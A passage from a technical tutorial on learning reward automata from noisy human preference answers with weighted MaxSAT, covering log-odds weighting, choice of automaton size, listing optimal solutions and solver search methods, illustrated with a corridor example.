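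The common shortcut of counting a tie as half a win and half a loss gives the wrong result here. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes earlier work that used it. With plain counting, the answer "u and v are equally good" would become half an answer for u and half for v. An automaton that ranks the words equally would violate both halves, for a penalty of 1, while one that ranks them apart would violate only one, for a penalty of 0.5, so the solver would favour automata that contradict the answer.

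### Errors that depend on the reward gap

People make more mistakes when two trajectories are close in value. The usual way to model this is Bradley–Terry, which *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies to trajectory comparisons. If trajectory v earns Δ more reward than trajectory w, the person prefers v with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where β measures how reliably the person follows the reward. As β approaches infinity, the comparisons become hard constraints.

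In this model, the log-odds that an answer is correct are βΔ. The weight therefore depends on the gap Δ, which depends on the automaton that the solver is still looking for. If ranks are equally spaced and a gap of one rank gives an error rate of 20%, a gap of two ranks gives 5.9%. The same answer should then have a weight of 1.39 in a candidate automaton where the gap is one rank and 2.77 in one where it is two.

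With two ranks, the two-clause encoding above represents the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The ranks of two words can only be equal or one step apart, so one error rate and the random choice for ties cover every case.

With more ranks, an exact encoding is possible if the practitioner fixes β and assumes equal steps between ranks. For three ranks and a 20% error rate at one step, the cost of the answer "v over w" depends on the two ranks as follows:

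| Rank of v minus rank of w | Cost | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| −1 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| −2 | 2.83 | 1.22 |

Each increase becomes the weight of one soft clause, which has its own relaxation variable and hard clauses that require v to be at least that many steps above w. Every answer then needs 2(R − 1) soft clauses. The first cost, 0.06, can be left out because it applies to every automaton. The assumption of equal steps is strong, since a person may care much more about one difference in rank than another.

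A simpler approximation is to group the answers by how close in quality the two trajectories seemed to the person. If errors were independent, the repeat rates in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would correspond to error rates of about 15% for "much better" choices and 29% for "slightly better" ones, which give weights of 1.70 and 0.88. The samples are small, but a practitioner can collect the same ratings and estimate the weights from a pilot study.

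Another option is to solve with fixed weights, list several automata whose total weight of violated soft clauses is close to the minimum, and then score each with the full Bradley–Terry model. This avoids a more complicated formula, but it can miss the best automaton if the fixed weights rank it too low to be listed.

### Penalties in a published reward machine learner

Parac and colleagues use ILASP to learn reward machines from unreliable event detections, and their penalties are the closest published example of weighting for this kind of machine. For each noisy trace, their method draws ten possible event sequences according to the detection probabilities. It then merges identical sequences into one example with the penalty:

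- e_pen = w_c × (k_noisy + w_o × k_RM).

The class weight w_c is 1 divided by the number of examples in the same class, where the classes are reaching the goal, hitting a dead end and doing neither. The duplicate count k_noisy is the number of identical sequences drawn from noisy traces, and k_RM is the number generated from the previous reward machine. The origin weight w_o, set to 0.25, makes these generated sequences count for less.

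In a task where the agent fetches coffee without stepping on decorations, early random behaviour produces more dead ends than successes, so a learner without class weights at first found only the rule about decorations. Adding the weights made training faster and more stable. Once trained, an agent repeats a few routes, and its new traces no longer cover the rest of the task. Adding examples from the previous machine therefore made training much faster on a harder task with 80% accurate sensors.

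The duplicate count transfers most directly to comparisons. Parac and colleagues' duplicates are guesses about what happened in a recording, so ten copies can come from a single run, whereas ten separate judgments by a person are ten observations. If the event detector gives probabilities, a practitioner could draw several possible event words for each recording and divide the weight of each judgment among the resulting pairs.

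Class weights are harder to justify for comparisons. "u over v" and "v over u" are not classes, since swapping the order on the screen turns one into the other. The solver may still discard the few answers about a rare event. Law and colleagues had this problem with video data, where only 22 of 24,530 examples showed a change in who was meeting whom. They gave those examples a penalty of 100 because they expected the learner to treat them as noise otherwise. Such a penalty reflects how much the rare cases matter, but it also makes the solver less likely to discard any wrong answers among them. Asking more questions about the rare event adds weight without this risk.

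The origin weight can distinguish answers from different sources, such as experts and crowd workers, but it is better to base it on their error rates than to pick it by hand. Artificial answers from an earlier automaton should normally stay out of the data, because they add no evidence beyond the human answers that produced that automaton, and those answers are still in the formula.

Parac and colleagues also scale the penalties to a fixed total, the penalty budget, which is 3,200 by default. The budget determines how much explaining the examples matters compared with keeping the machine simple. In a task where the agent fetches coffee and mail, budgets of 100 and 200 gave machines too simple to solve the task reliably. With small budgets, some penalties also round down to zero.

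A fixed penalty budget can make the learner keep switching between two wrong machines. In Parac and colleagues' example, reaching either A or B completes the task, the penalties add up to 10, and an extra transition adds 6 to the total the learner minimizes. After one success at A and two at B, the penalties for rejecting the A and B traces are about 3 and 7, so the learner chooses a machine that accepts only B. After two more successes at A, the penalties are 6 and 4, so it chooses one that accepts only A. The correct machine, which accepts both, always has a higher total. The first few switches need only two or three new traces each, but the number eventually grows exponentially, reaching about 500 million by the hundredth machine, so the cycle is mainly a theoretical problem.

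Log-odds weights avoid this cycle because an answer keeps its weight when new answers arrive. Scaling all the weights by the same factor makes no difference when the number of states is fixed, but it matters if the objective also penalizes extra states.

### One answer with too much weight

The corridor example shows the effect of giving a wrong answer too much weight. The automaton still has two states, and plain counting still penalizes a tie as much as a reversal. Answers (1) to (5) have weight 1, and the wrong answer (6) has weight W.

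| Automaton | Violated answers | Cost at W = 4 | Cost at W = 5 | Cost at W = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (6) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| True, with ranks swapped | (1) to (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The other 14 | (1) to (6) | 9 | 10 | 11 |

Below 5, the solver returns the true automaton. At 5, two opposite automata are equally good, and the solver may return either. Above 5, it returns the automaton that gives higher reward to odd numbers of crossings, so an agent trained with it would learn to stop at the far end of the corridor instead of at the charger.

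A logging fault that stores answer (6) six times is enough to cause this. A practitioner should therefore check whether identical records come from separate judgments before adding their weights. Making answer (6) a hard clause has the same effect as giving it unlimited weight.

With actual log-odds weights, the mistake would have to be much larger. If the other five answers each have an error rate of 20%, their combined odds of being correct are 4^5, or 1,024 to 1. Answer (6) outweighs them only if the practitioner puts its chance of being wrong below 1 in 1,025.

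Tie costs change how the method fails. If the assumed error rate stays at 20% for the other answers, the automata that rank everything equally have the lowest cost once the rate for answer (6) falls below about 4.8%. The reversed automaton is never optimal, because its cost is 6.93 and theirs is at most 3.04. The result is still useless, but it is easier to notice than a reversed preference.

### Different weights for different people

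When several people with the same preference answer questions, each person's answers can have a weight based on that person's error rate. An expert with a 10% error rate has a weight of 2.20, and a crowd worker with a 30% error rate has 0.85. It takes three crowd workers who disagree with the expert to outweigh the expert's answer, because two have a combined weight of only 1.69 and three have 2.54.

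*A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) proves that log-odds weights remain optimal when people skip some tasks, provided that the chance of skipping does not depend on the correct label. People with different preferences need separate automata, because their differences are not errors, which no choice of weights can change.

Berend and Kontorovich also show that the chance of a weighted vote being wrong falls roughly exponentially with a sum in which each voter contributes (1/2 − e) × ln((1 − e)/e), where e is the voter's error rate. By this measure, one answer at a 10% error rate is worth about two at 20% or five at 30%, so paying for careful answers can be cheaper than collecting more careless ones.

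The error rates have to be estimated, and small tests can give misleading estimates. If a person answers all 20 control questions correctly, the estimated error rate is zero and the weight is infinite, so all their answers would become hard clauses. Berend and Kontorovich's Bayesian approach avoids this by starting from a prior belief about accuracy. If the prior treats every accuracy as equally plausible, a person with c correct answers out of m gets the weight ln((c + 1)/(m − c + 1)). A perfect score on 20 questions then gives 3.04, and 18 correct answers give 1.85 instead of the 2.20 obtained from the unadjusted error rate.

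Even with 100 control questions and a true error rate of 20%, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.25, so it will usually fall between 0.9 and 1.9. Small differences between people's scores are therefore a poor reason to give those people different weights.

Without control questions, the practitioner can estimate the rates from the solver's result. *Weight Learning in a Probabilistic Extension of Answer Set Programs* (2018) proves that, for one class of weighted logic programs, the most likely weight of a rule is the logarithm of the ratio of its satisfied cases to its violated ones. By analogy, a person with 80 satisfied and 20 violated answers gets a weight of ln 4, or about 1.39. The practitioner can solve with equal weights, estimate each person's weight this way and solve again. This loop is biased because an automaton fitted to the answers also fits some of the errors,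 and people whose answers agree with the first automaton get more weight in the next solve.

Unequal weights also change what an error tolerance means. Gaglione and colleagues let each trace have its own weight, with the weights summing to 1, and their threshold κ limits the share of violated weight. Suppose half the answers have an error rate of 10% and half have 30%. On average, 20% of the answers are wrong, but they carry only 15.6% of the weight because the less reliable answers have lower weights. A value of κ based on the number of wrong answers would be too high.

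### Errors that share a cause

Adding log-odds assumes independent errors, which Berend and Kontorovich call the only truly restrictive assumption behind the voting result. The assumption fails in an example from Parac and colleagues, where an agent stands still at a coffee machine while its sensor repeats the same uncertain detection. After one detection, the agent's belief that it has collected coffee is 65%. Treating two more detections as independent raises it to 96%, although nothing new has happened.

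Repeated comparisons can mislead in the same way if people remember what they chose. Suppose a person with a 20% error rate gives the same answer five times. With probability 0.5, they were repeating their first answer from memory; otherwise, the five judgments were independent. The probability of five correct answers is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8^5 = 0.564, and the probability of five wrong ones is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2^5 = 0.100. The logarithm of their ratio is 1.73, so the five answers together should get a weight only slightly above the 1.39 for a single answer. Adding five separate weights would give 6.93.

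Spacing out repeated questions and mixing them with others makes the answers more independent. If that is not possible, the identical answers can share one relaxation variable with the reduced weight.

Tiredness or a misread instruction can spoil a whole session. A practitioner can model this with one variable for the session, added to every hard clause of its answers, like the variable c_u for a faulty recording. Suppose a session is bad with probability s, and all n answers in a bad session are coin flips. The soft clause that keeps the session should then have the weight:

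- ln((1 − s)/s) + n × ln(2(1 − e)).

The first term reflects how rare bad sessions are, and the second is the penalty for treating n answers as coin flips. For a session of 20 answers, with s at 5% and e at 10%, the weight is 2.94 + 11.76 = 14.70. Reversing seven answers carries a penalty of 15.38, so the solver discards the session if the automaton would otherwise reverse seven or more. It treats six or fewer as separate mistakes. Without the second term, the penalty for discarding the session would be only 2.94, and the solver would discard all 20 answers to avoid reversing two.

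## Choosing the number of states and reading the discard count

D(k) is the smallest number of answers that any automaton with at most k states violates. It never rises as k grows, because an automaton with at most k states also has at most k + 1. If a computed curve rises, the program has a bug or the solver stopped before it reached the minimum. With enough states, the curve falls to the lower bound from the cycle audit and stays there. Since adding states never worsens the fit, a practitioner needs some other reason to stop.

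### The corridor curve

For the six corridor answers, D(k) is 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 for k = 1 to 6 states. A one-state automaton ranks all words equally and so violates every answer, while the true two-state automaton violates only answer (6). We still need to show that automata with three, four or five states cannot violate fewer answers than those with two.

The corridor has one event symbol, so each state has a single outgoing transition, and the states the automaton visits form a path that closes into a loop. *Latvian Quantum Finite State Automata for Unary Languages* and similar work use this form as standard, and *Prime Accessible Deterministic Automata* (2026) adds that the lengths of the path and the loop determine all the transitions. In a five-state automaton, the words a^0 to a^4 reach five different states, and the fifth crossing leads back to one of them. Whichever state that is,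 two words get the same rank although the answers require different ranks.

| The fifth crossing leads to the state of | Words with equal rank | What the answers require |
|---|---|---|
| a^0 | a^6 and a^1 | a^6 over a^5 over a^4 over a^1 |
| a^1 | a^5 and a^1 | a^5 over a^4 over a^1 |
| a^2 | a^6 and a^3 | a^6 over a^5 over a^4 over a^3 |
| a^3 | a^5 and a^3 | a^5 over a^4 over a^3 |
| a^4 | a^5 and a^4 | a^5 over a^4 |

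With four states, the fourth crossing leads back to the state reached by a^0, a^1, a^2 or a^3. The resulting ties in rank are, respectively, a^5 with a^1, a^4 with a^1, a^5 with a^3, and a^4 with a^3, and each contradicts the answers. Smaller automata need no separate check, because any that satisfied all six answers could be expanded to four states. Copying the state where the loop begins, and sending the path through the copy first, adds a state without changing the rank of any word.

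With six states, the sixth crossing can lead back to the state of a^0 or a^2. If it returns to the state of a^2, the states of a^1 and a^3 have rank 1, the state of a^4 has rank 2, the state of a^5 has rank 3, and the state shared by a^2 and a^6 has rank 4. The state of a^0 can have any rank, since no answer mentions the empty word. The resulting automaton satisfies all six answers, including the wrong one.

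### A price for each state

One way to choose k is to minimise mk + D(k), which gives each state a weight of m and each discarded answer a weight of 1. In the corridor, two states give a lower total than one if 2m + 1 < m + 6, which means m < 5, and a lower total than six if 2m + 1 < 6m, which means m > 0.25. Three, four and five states never minimise the total, because they discard no fewer answers than two states do.

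| States | Discards | Total at m = 0.1 | Total at m = 1 | Total at m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.3 | 4 | 19 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 31 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 6 | 36 |

A single MaxSAT formula can make this choice. The practitioner sets k to the largest size worth considering and adds a variable used(i) for each state i, with these clauses:

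- ¬x(v,i) ∨ used(i), for every node v and state i (hard)
- ¬used(i) ∨ ¬y(l,i,j) ∨ used(j), for every symbol l and pair of states i and j (hard)
- ¬used(i), for every state i (soft, weight m)

The second group stops the automaton from keeping a free state for words outside the data. Parac and colleagues also give their learner a maximum set of states and let it use fewer. They require the states in use to have the lowest numbers, which removes many duplicate solutions. Their penalty is on the length of the rules that describe the machine, so a complicated transition condition increases the total penalty even if the number of states stays the same.

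*Knowledge Refinement via Rule Selection* (2019) argues that adding error and size is not meaningful because they are different kinds of quantity, and proposes computing the Pareto front instead. A solution is on the front if no other solution improves one quantity without making the other worse. In the corridor, the front consists of one state with six discards, two states with one discard, and six states with none.

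Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Single-Objective to Bi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability Solving* that using a fixed penalty m per state can also miss part of the Pareto front. Suppose D(k) is 12, 9 and 2 for one, two and three states. Two states beat one only if m is below 3, and beat three only if m is above 7, so no penalty selects two states, and a practitioner who sees only the penalized solution won't learn that this option exists.

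Solving once for each number of states k gives the whole Pareto front of states against discards. BiOptSat, an algorithm by Jabs and colleagues, finds the same front by minimising the two quantities in turn. Applied to automata, it would find the smallest size, minimise the discards at that size, then require fewer discards and look for the smallest size again. In the corridor example, it would go from one state to two and then to six, but the solver would still have to prove that three to five states are not enough for a perfect fit.

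### A published learner with the same trade-off

The closest published use of MaxSAT for this trade-off is in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024), where the programs are sets of if-then rules. The system, MaxSynth, minimises the number of literals in the program plus the number of training examples that the program misclassifies. It generates small programs in order of size and saves those that cover at least one positive example, even if they also cover negative ones. A MaxSAT solver then chooses which saved programs to combine.

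The formula has one variable for each saved program, true if the combination includes it, and one for each example, true if the combination covers it. Hard clauses keep the program and example variables consistent. Including a program violates a soft clause whose weight is the program's size, and each misclassified example violates a soft clause of weight 1. MaxSynth also generates and tests recursive programs, but it leaves them out of the combinations because two recursive programs together can cover examples that neither covers alone. Automata have a similar problem, since adding a transition can change the final state of many words at once. The cost function therefore carries over to automata more easily than the combination step.

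MaxSynth stops generating larger programs once their size alone would reach the lowest total cost found so far. The search over k can use the same rule for automata, stopping once mk + F is at least the lowest total, where F is the lower bound from the cycle audit. In the corridor with m = 1, the total cost is 3 with two states and at least 3 with three states, even before counting discards, so the solver doesn't need to try three or more states.

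MaxSynth, which extends Popper, was significantly more accurate than Popper on 25 of 42 tasks and significantly less accurate on 4. On a task about the rules of a coin game, with 20% of the training labels flipped, MaxSynth classified every test example correctly, while Popper, which allows no false positives, classified only half of them correctly.

On another game task with no wrong labels, MaxSynth reached 75% accuracy and Popper 100%. MaxSynth selected a program of size 5 that misclassified two training examples, for a total of 7, over the correct program, which had a total of 11 from its size alone. If each misclassified example had added more than 3 to the total, the correct program would have had the lower total. Hocquette and colleagues note that such weights are easy to add, but they don't give a rule for setting them.

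### Description length

The minimum description length principle provides such a rule. It measures both quantities in bits and selects the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the simplest version, the two-part code, which encodes the model and then encodes the data using the model. A larger model is chosen only if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first.

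A reward automaton with k states, E event symbols and up to k ranks takes k(E + 1) log₂ k bits to describe, because each of its kE transitions has one of k targets and each state has one of k ranks. If the automaton ranks all M compared pairs strictly and disagrees with d of the answers, recording d takes log₂(M + 1) bits. Identifying those d answers takes another log₂ C(M, d) bits, where C(M, d) is the number of ways to choose d answers out of M. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses the same kind of count for a sample drawn from a finite set. When the automaton ranks two words equally, recording which one the person chose takes one bit.

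In the corridor, a one-state automaton takes no bits and the six answers take six. The true two-state automaton takes 4 bits and its one exception takes 5.4, for a total of 9.4. The six-state automaton takes 33.8. Minimizing description length therefore selects one state, because six answers are too few to justify more. If one answer in six is wrong and every question compares an even run with an odd one, the two-state automaton first gives a shorter description than the one-state automaton at 18 answers, with 17.9 bits against 18. At 60 answers, it needs 46 bits against 60.

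The same calculation gives a penalty for each added state in larger problems. With five symbols, going from five states to six adds 23.4 bits. At an error rate of 20%, violating one more answer adds log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits, which is the log-odds weight in base 2. A sixth state is therefore justified only if it reduces the number of discards by about 12, or by about 7 at an error rate of 10%. These figures are much higher than the penalty of 1 that a practitioner might copy from Hocquette and colleagues, whose unit of size is a single literal.

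The result depends on how the code describes the automaton. The code above gives different descriptions to automata that differ only in how their states are numbered. Removing this redundancy lowers the reduction in discards needed to justify a sixth state from 11.7 to 10.5. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* warns of the same dependence in models with numerical parameters, where the precision of the parameters affects the trade-off. Description length is best for ruling out sizes that are clearly too large, but it cannot settle a choice between two sizes whose totals differ by only a few bits.

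### The bend in the curve

A practitioner can also plot D(k) and choose the number of states at which the steep fall ends. In the corridor example, the curve falls by five at the second state and stays flat for the next three, so the bend is obvious. With real data, the curve may fall a little with every added state, because each one can fit a few wrong comparisons.

Simulation shows how much the discard count would fall because of errors alone when a state is added. The practitioner repeatedly labels the same comparisons with the fitted k-state automaton, reverses labels at random at the estimated error rate, and measures how much the count falls from k to k + 1 states. If the count falls much more on the real data than on most of the simulated sets, the extra state probably reflects the person's preference. This can take hundreds of solver runs, so it suits small problems or a final choice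 between two sizes.

In the corridor example, the true automaton gives the correct answers to all six questions, ranking a^4 above a^5 in question (6). If one answer is reversed, four states are enough to fit all six answers when the reversed one is (2) or (3), but five are needed when it is (1), (4) or (5), and six when it is (6). A single mistake never makes the discard count fall at three states, so a fall there would have suggested that the person cares about more than where the run ends.

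A pilot can narrow the choice further. In the earlier example, with about 40 wrong answers and a cap of 52, a size with D(k) = 70 is almost certainly too small, while an automaton with D(k) = 10 is probably fitting many of the errors.

### Held-out answers

Another rule is to fit an automaton of each size to part of the data and count how many of the remaining answers it violates. All answers about the same pair of words should go on the same side of the split, since otherwise the automaton would be tested on pairs used to fit it.

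Suppose we hold out each of the corridor's six answers in turn and fit an automaton to the other five. The two-state fit is the true automaton every time, and it violates only answer (6), so it makes one error in six. With six states, the total can be anywhere from zero to six errors, depending on which optimal automaton the solver returns each time. This is because none of the six answers follows from the other five, so a six-state automaton that fits five perfectly may satisfy or violate the sixth. The error count from testing only the first automaton found may therefore reflect chance, and practitioners should test several optimal ones at each size.

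The held-out answers contain mistakes too. At an error rate of 20%, even the true automaton violates about 10 of 50 answers, with a standard deviation of nearly 3. If two automata of different sizes differ by only one or two violations, that is weak evidence for either, and the smaller one is the better choice.

An automaton can also be accurate on new data and still have far too many states. *DeepDFA* (2024) compares a neural method for learning automata with a method that extracts them from a trained recurrent network, using strings with 1% of the labels wrong. In one test with a ten-state target, the extracted automaton was more accurate but had over ten times as many states as the target. The neural method was slightly less accurate, and its automata had 11.5 states on average.

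### What the discard count means

The true automaton violates exactly the wrong answers. If it has at most k states and the other hard constraints are correct, it is one of the automata over which D(k) takes the minimum. The discard count D(k) is therefore a lower bound on the number of wrong answers.

This bound can be tighter than the one from the cycle audit. With the audit's seventh corridor answer added, the cycle bound is 1, while D(2) is 2, the correct number of mistakes. This improvement assumes that two states are enough. One state is not enough, so D(1), which is 7, is not a valid bound.

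The discard count is a poor estimate of the error rate, because an automaton with extra states can fit wrong answers. In five out of six of the single-mistake cases above, a five-state automaton fits every answer, so the count would be zero even though one answer is wrong. Repeating questions measures the error rate more directly.

A low discard count also does not prove that the true automaton is small. Rahmani and Fu note that, even in data without errors, the automaton that generated the sample may be larger than one with at most k states that agrees with it. Errors add more possibilities. The six corridor answers could come from a person with the two-state preference who made one mistake, or from someone with an odd six-state preference who made none. We cannot tell which from the answers alone, so choosing two states means judging that one mistake is more plausible than four extra states.

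### Discarded answers that are correct

Even when D(k) equals the number of mistakes, the solver may have discarded a correct answer and kept a wrong one. Suppose a four-state automaton returns to its initial state after four crossings. Then a^4, a^5 and a^6 end in the same states as a^0, a^1 and a^2. Answer (4) requires a^0 to rank above a^1, and answer (6) requires the opposite. If the automaton ranks the states reached by a^2, a^1, a^0 and a^3 in that order, from best to worst, it violates only answer (4), which is correct, and satisfies answer (6), which is wrong. Its discard count is 1, the same as the true automaton's.

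Checking every loop at every size gives all the ways to reach the minimum.

| States | Fewest discards | Which answers the automaton may discard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | all six |
| 2 | 1 | (6) |
| 3 | 1 | (6) |
| 4 | 1 | (4) or (6) |
| 5 | 1 | (4), (5) or (6) |
| 6 | 0 | none |

The discard count stays at 1 from two to five states, but the wrong answer becomes harder to identify as states are added. This is a good reason to choose the smallest size on a flat part of the curve, even if larger automata would take little compute to run.

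### Listing the optimal solutions

A solver normally returns one optimal solution, so the practitioner has to ask for the others. Listing the different sets of discarded answers is usually enough. After each solution, the practitioner adds a hard clause that requires the automaton to keep at least one of the answers just discarded. For the set {(4)}, the clause is ¬b_4. The search ends when the minimum weight rises. Renumbering the states does not change which answers are discarded, so it adds no duplicates to the list.

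The Python toolkit PySAT can do this with its MaxSAT solver, RC2. The solver's enumerate() method returns solutions from best to worst, and setting its block option to −1 makes it list different sets of violated soft clauses. In a documentation example where at most one of three soft clauses can hold, RC2 returns three solutions that violate two clauses and then one that violates all three, so someone who wants only the optimal solutions would stop after the third. *Scuttle* (Jabs, Berg and Järvisalo, 2026) presents a tool that can list such sets for every point on the Pareto front, which would cover all the useful sizes in one run.

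Listing the automata themselves requires extra constraints. A transition that no word in the data uses can lead anywhere without affecting the fit. Ulyantsev and colleagues force such transitions to return to the state they start from, so that the list does not fill up with automata that differ only there. The rank of a state where no compared word ends needs a fixed value for the same reason. Keeping the solver running between solutions saves time. For ten-state automata and 50 strings, listing all the smallest ones took 7.8 seconds on average, compared with 206 seconds when the solver restarted each time.

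The number of optimal sets can grow very quickly, but the practitioner can find the answers that all of them discard without listing every set. The practitioner takes one optimal solution, makes one of its discarded answers a hard constraint and solves again. If the minimum discard count rises, every optimal solution discards that answer. Checking all the discarded answers this way takes at most one extra run for each. Values that are the same in all solutions are called a backbone, and PySAT includes several algorithms for computing backbones.

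Solutions that discard slightly more comparisons than the minimum can also matter, because a difference of one discard is weak evidence for choosing one automaton over another. The MaxSAT Evaluation's *Top-k track* (2020) tested solvers on returning several good solutions, for applications where some aspects of quality are hard to express in the objective. For example, a practitioner might reject an automaton because its loops make no sense for the task.

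### Asking the person again

The best answers to ask about again are those that every optimal solution discards. For two-state automata in the corridor, that is only answer (6). Suppose the person now correctly prefers a^4 to a^5. Both answers stay in the data, so any automaton must violate at least one of them. The discard counts for one to six states change from 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 to 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Six states now discard as many answers as two, so any penalty per state above 0 and below 6 selects the true automaton. With four or five states, discarding (6) is now the only optimal solution.

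If the optimal solutions have no discarded answer in common, as at four states with the original data, the practitioner should repeat questions whose answers only some of them discard. Repeating either (4) or (6) would work in that case, because a correct reply adds a violation to the automaton that kept the wrong answer.

An answer can be correct even if every optimal solution discards it. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer (6) twice. With four states, the solver must discard either both copies of (6) or the single answer (4), so every optimal solution discards (4), which is correct. The practitioner should ask the person about (4) before removing it, and should never let the program reverse an answer automatically.

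A new pair of words can test the same disagreement without repeating a question the person may remember. The four-state automaton that discards (4) ranks a^9 above a^8, because a^9 ends in the same state as a^1, and a^8 in the same state as a^0. The true automaton ranks a^8 higher, so the person's choice between the two runs gives new evidence about which automaton is right.

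## Running the solver as noise rises

The methods so far rely on the solver finishing. It finishes immediately on the corridor data, but wrong answers make the search harder, and at realistic error rates the solver may run out of time before it proves its automaton is the best one. The running time depends mainly on how many answers the solver has to discard, but also on its search method and on how the formula numbers the states.

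### How MaxSAT solvers search

*Integer Linear Programming Preprocessing for Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) divides MaxSAT algorithms into exact and heuristic ones. Only the exact ones prove that their solution is optimal. Many exact algorithms repeatedly call an ordinary SAT solver. *Iterative and Core-Guided MaxSAT Solving*, by Morgado, Heras and colleagues, surveys these methods.

Linear search limits the total weight of discarded answers and moves the limit step by step. Working downwards, it finds any automaton, then keeps lowering the limit below the best total so far until no automaton meets it. With two states in the corridor, the first solution might rank all words equally and discard all six answers. The next call allows at most five discards and might return the true automaton with its ranks swapped. The third allows at most four and returns the true automaton with one discard.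 The last call allows none and proves that no two-state automaton fits all six answers. Every call except the last returns an automaton, so a practitioner can stop at any time and keep the best one so far.

Raising the cost limit from zero takes only two calls here, since a limit of zero fails and a limit of one succeeds, but it produces no automaton until the end. Binary search tests the midpoint between the best cost found and the highest lower bound proved. It is safer when the weights are unequal, because linear search can then need exponentially many calls.

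Core-guided search begins by forbidding all discards. When the SAT solver finds no automaton, it returns a core, a set of answers of which at least one must be discarded. The search then allows one discard, only from the core, and calls the solver again. In the corridor, the first core might be answers (5) and (6), and the second call would then find the true automaton by discarding (6). In Morgado and colleagues' tests on non-random problems, core-guided algorithms generally failed on fewer problems than the older iterative ones.

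*Revising the Implicit Hitting Set Solver MaxHS* (Justus, Berg and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alternates between two solvers. A SAT solver finds cores, and an integer programming solver picks the hitting set with the lowest total weight, where a hitting set contains at least one answer from every core found so far. If some automaton violates only answers in that set, it is optimal, because no lower-weight set hits even the known cores. Otherwise, the SAT solver returns a new core and the loop continues.

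A two-state automaton can satisfy answers (1) to (5) together, or answer (6), but never (6) with any of the others. The smallest cores are therefore the five pairs that join (6) to each other answer. The lowest-weight set that contains an answer from every pair is (6) alone, with a weight of 1. Without (6), the set must contain all of (1) to (5), with a total weight of 5. Raising the weight of (6) above 5 makes this second set the lighter one, which is why the solver returned the reversed automaton in the earlier weighting example.

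The solver doesn't need to find all five cores. Suppose it first finds the core made up of (5) and (6), and the integer programming solver picks (5) to discard. The remaining constraints still conflict, so the SAT solver returns another core, such as (4) and (6). Discarding (6) is now the only way to hit both cores at a cost of 1, and it gives the true automaton.

Branch-and-bound solvers fix variables one at a time. They abandon a partial assignment once a lower bound on the total weight of the soft clauses it will violate reaches the lowest total found so far.

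Local search is a heuristic that starts from a random assignment and flips one variable at a time to satisfy more clauses. It can't prove that a solution is optimal. Single flips suit the automaton formula poorly because changing one transition can require many of them. Suppose a two-state corridor automaton sends every crossing to the second state, which has the lower rank. Reaching the true automaton means redirecting one transition, which changes two transition variables, six variables that place a^2, a^4 and a^6 in states, and three rank variables. The hard clauses hold again only after all eleven flips. A search that edits the transition table and reruns the words through it makes the same change in one move.

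### Cores that need no solver

A practitioner can read some cores directly from the answer graph. A preference cycle is a core at any number of states. With final-state ranks, a chain of k strict answers is also a core at k states, because it needs k + 1 different ranks. The corridor has three chains of two answers: (5) with (6), (6) with (2), and (6) with (4). These are three of the five smallest cores at two states. The other two, (6) with (1) and (6) with (3), come from the transitions. Answers (1) and (3) each force the two states to alternate with even runs ranked higher, and (6) requires the opposite.

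Each known core can become a hard clause, such as b_5 ∨ b_6, which requires the solver to discard at least one of the core's answers. The clause excludes no valid solution, since every automaton violates at least one of those answers. The number of known cores that share no answers also gives a lower bound on how many answers must be discarded, before the solver starts. Nobody appears to have measured how much time these clauses save. There can be very many long chains, so it makes sense to add clauses for only some of them.

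### Why each wrong answer costs time

If all answers have weight 1, each core raises the lower bound by 1, so a basic core-guided solver needs D(k) unsatisfiability proofs before it reaches the optimum. If the best automaton discards 38 of 200 answers, the solver needs 38 proofs. Linear search from above needs only one, but that proof must rule out every way of discarding 37 or fewer answers.

The number of possible discard sets rises steeply with the number of answers discarded. With 250 answers, there are 31,125 ways to discard two and about 7.8 billion ways to discard five. With 200 answers, there are about 2 × 10^42 ways to discard 40. The solver avoids trying them one by one because each core rules out every discard set that contains none of its answers. In the corridor, the core of (5) and (6) rules out four of the six single discards. Larger cores rule out fewer sets, so a problem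 whose conflicts each involve many answers is harder than one with many conflicts that each involve only a few.

Noise also removes the exact learners' shortcut of assigning some tree nodes to different states in advance. To find these nodes, Heule and Verwer build a consistency graph, which joins any two nodes that cannot share a state if the labels are correct. If c nodes are all joined to one another (a clique), the automaton needs at least c states, so the search can start at that size.

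The corridor shows why this requires correct answers. If we trusted all six answers, the nodes a^0 to a^5 would form a clique. For example, a^1 and a^3 could not share a state, because then a^3 and a^5 would share one too, and answers (6) and (2) together rank a^5 above a^3. The search would start at six states and never try the true automaton. Without answer (6), the largest clique has two nodes.

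A practitioner can still build a consistency graph from the answers treated as hard constraints. If those answers are correct, the size of the graph's largest clique is a lower bound on the automaton's size.

### Numbering the states breadth-first

Without the clique, the solver needs another way to avoid renumbered copies of the same automaton. Ulyantsev and colleagues number the states in breadth-first order. The initial state is number 1. The procedure then goes through the states in numerical order, follows each state's transitions in alphabetical order of their symbols, and gives each new state the next free number.

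To express this in clauses, let edge(i,j) be true if any symbol leads from state i to state j. The parent of state j is the lowest-numbered state with an edge to j. Hard clauses impose three rules:

- Every state except the initial one has a parent with a lower number.
- The parent of state j + 1 never has a lower number than the parent of state j.
- If states j and j + 1 have the same parent, the alphabetically first symbol that leads to j comes before the first symbol that leads to j + 1.

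With E symbols, the number of clauses grows as k³ + k²E². A depth-first version also works, but its clause count grows as k⁴ + k³E². The rules involve only transitions, so they remain valid however many answers are wrong. They can't be combined with state numbers fixed by a clique, because the two methods may number the same states differently.

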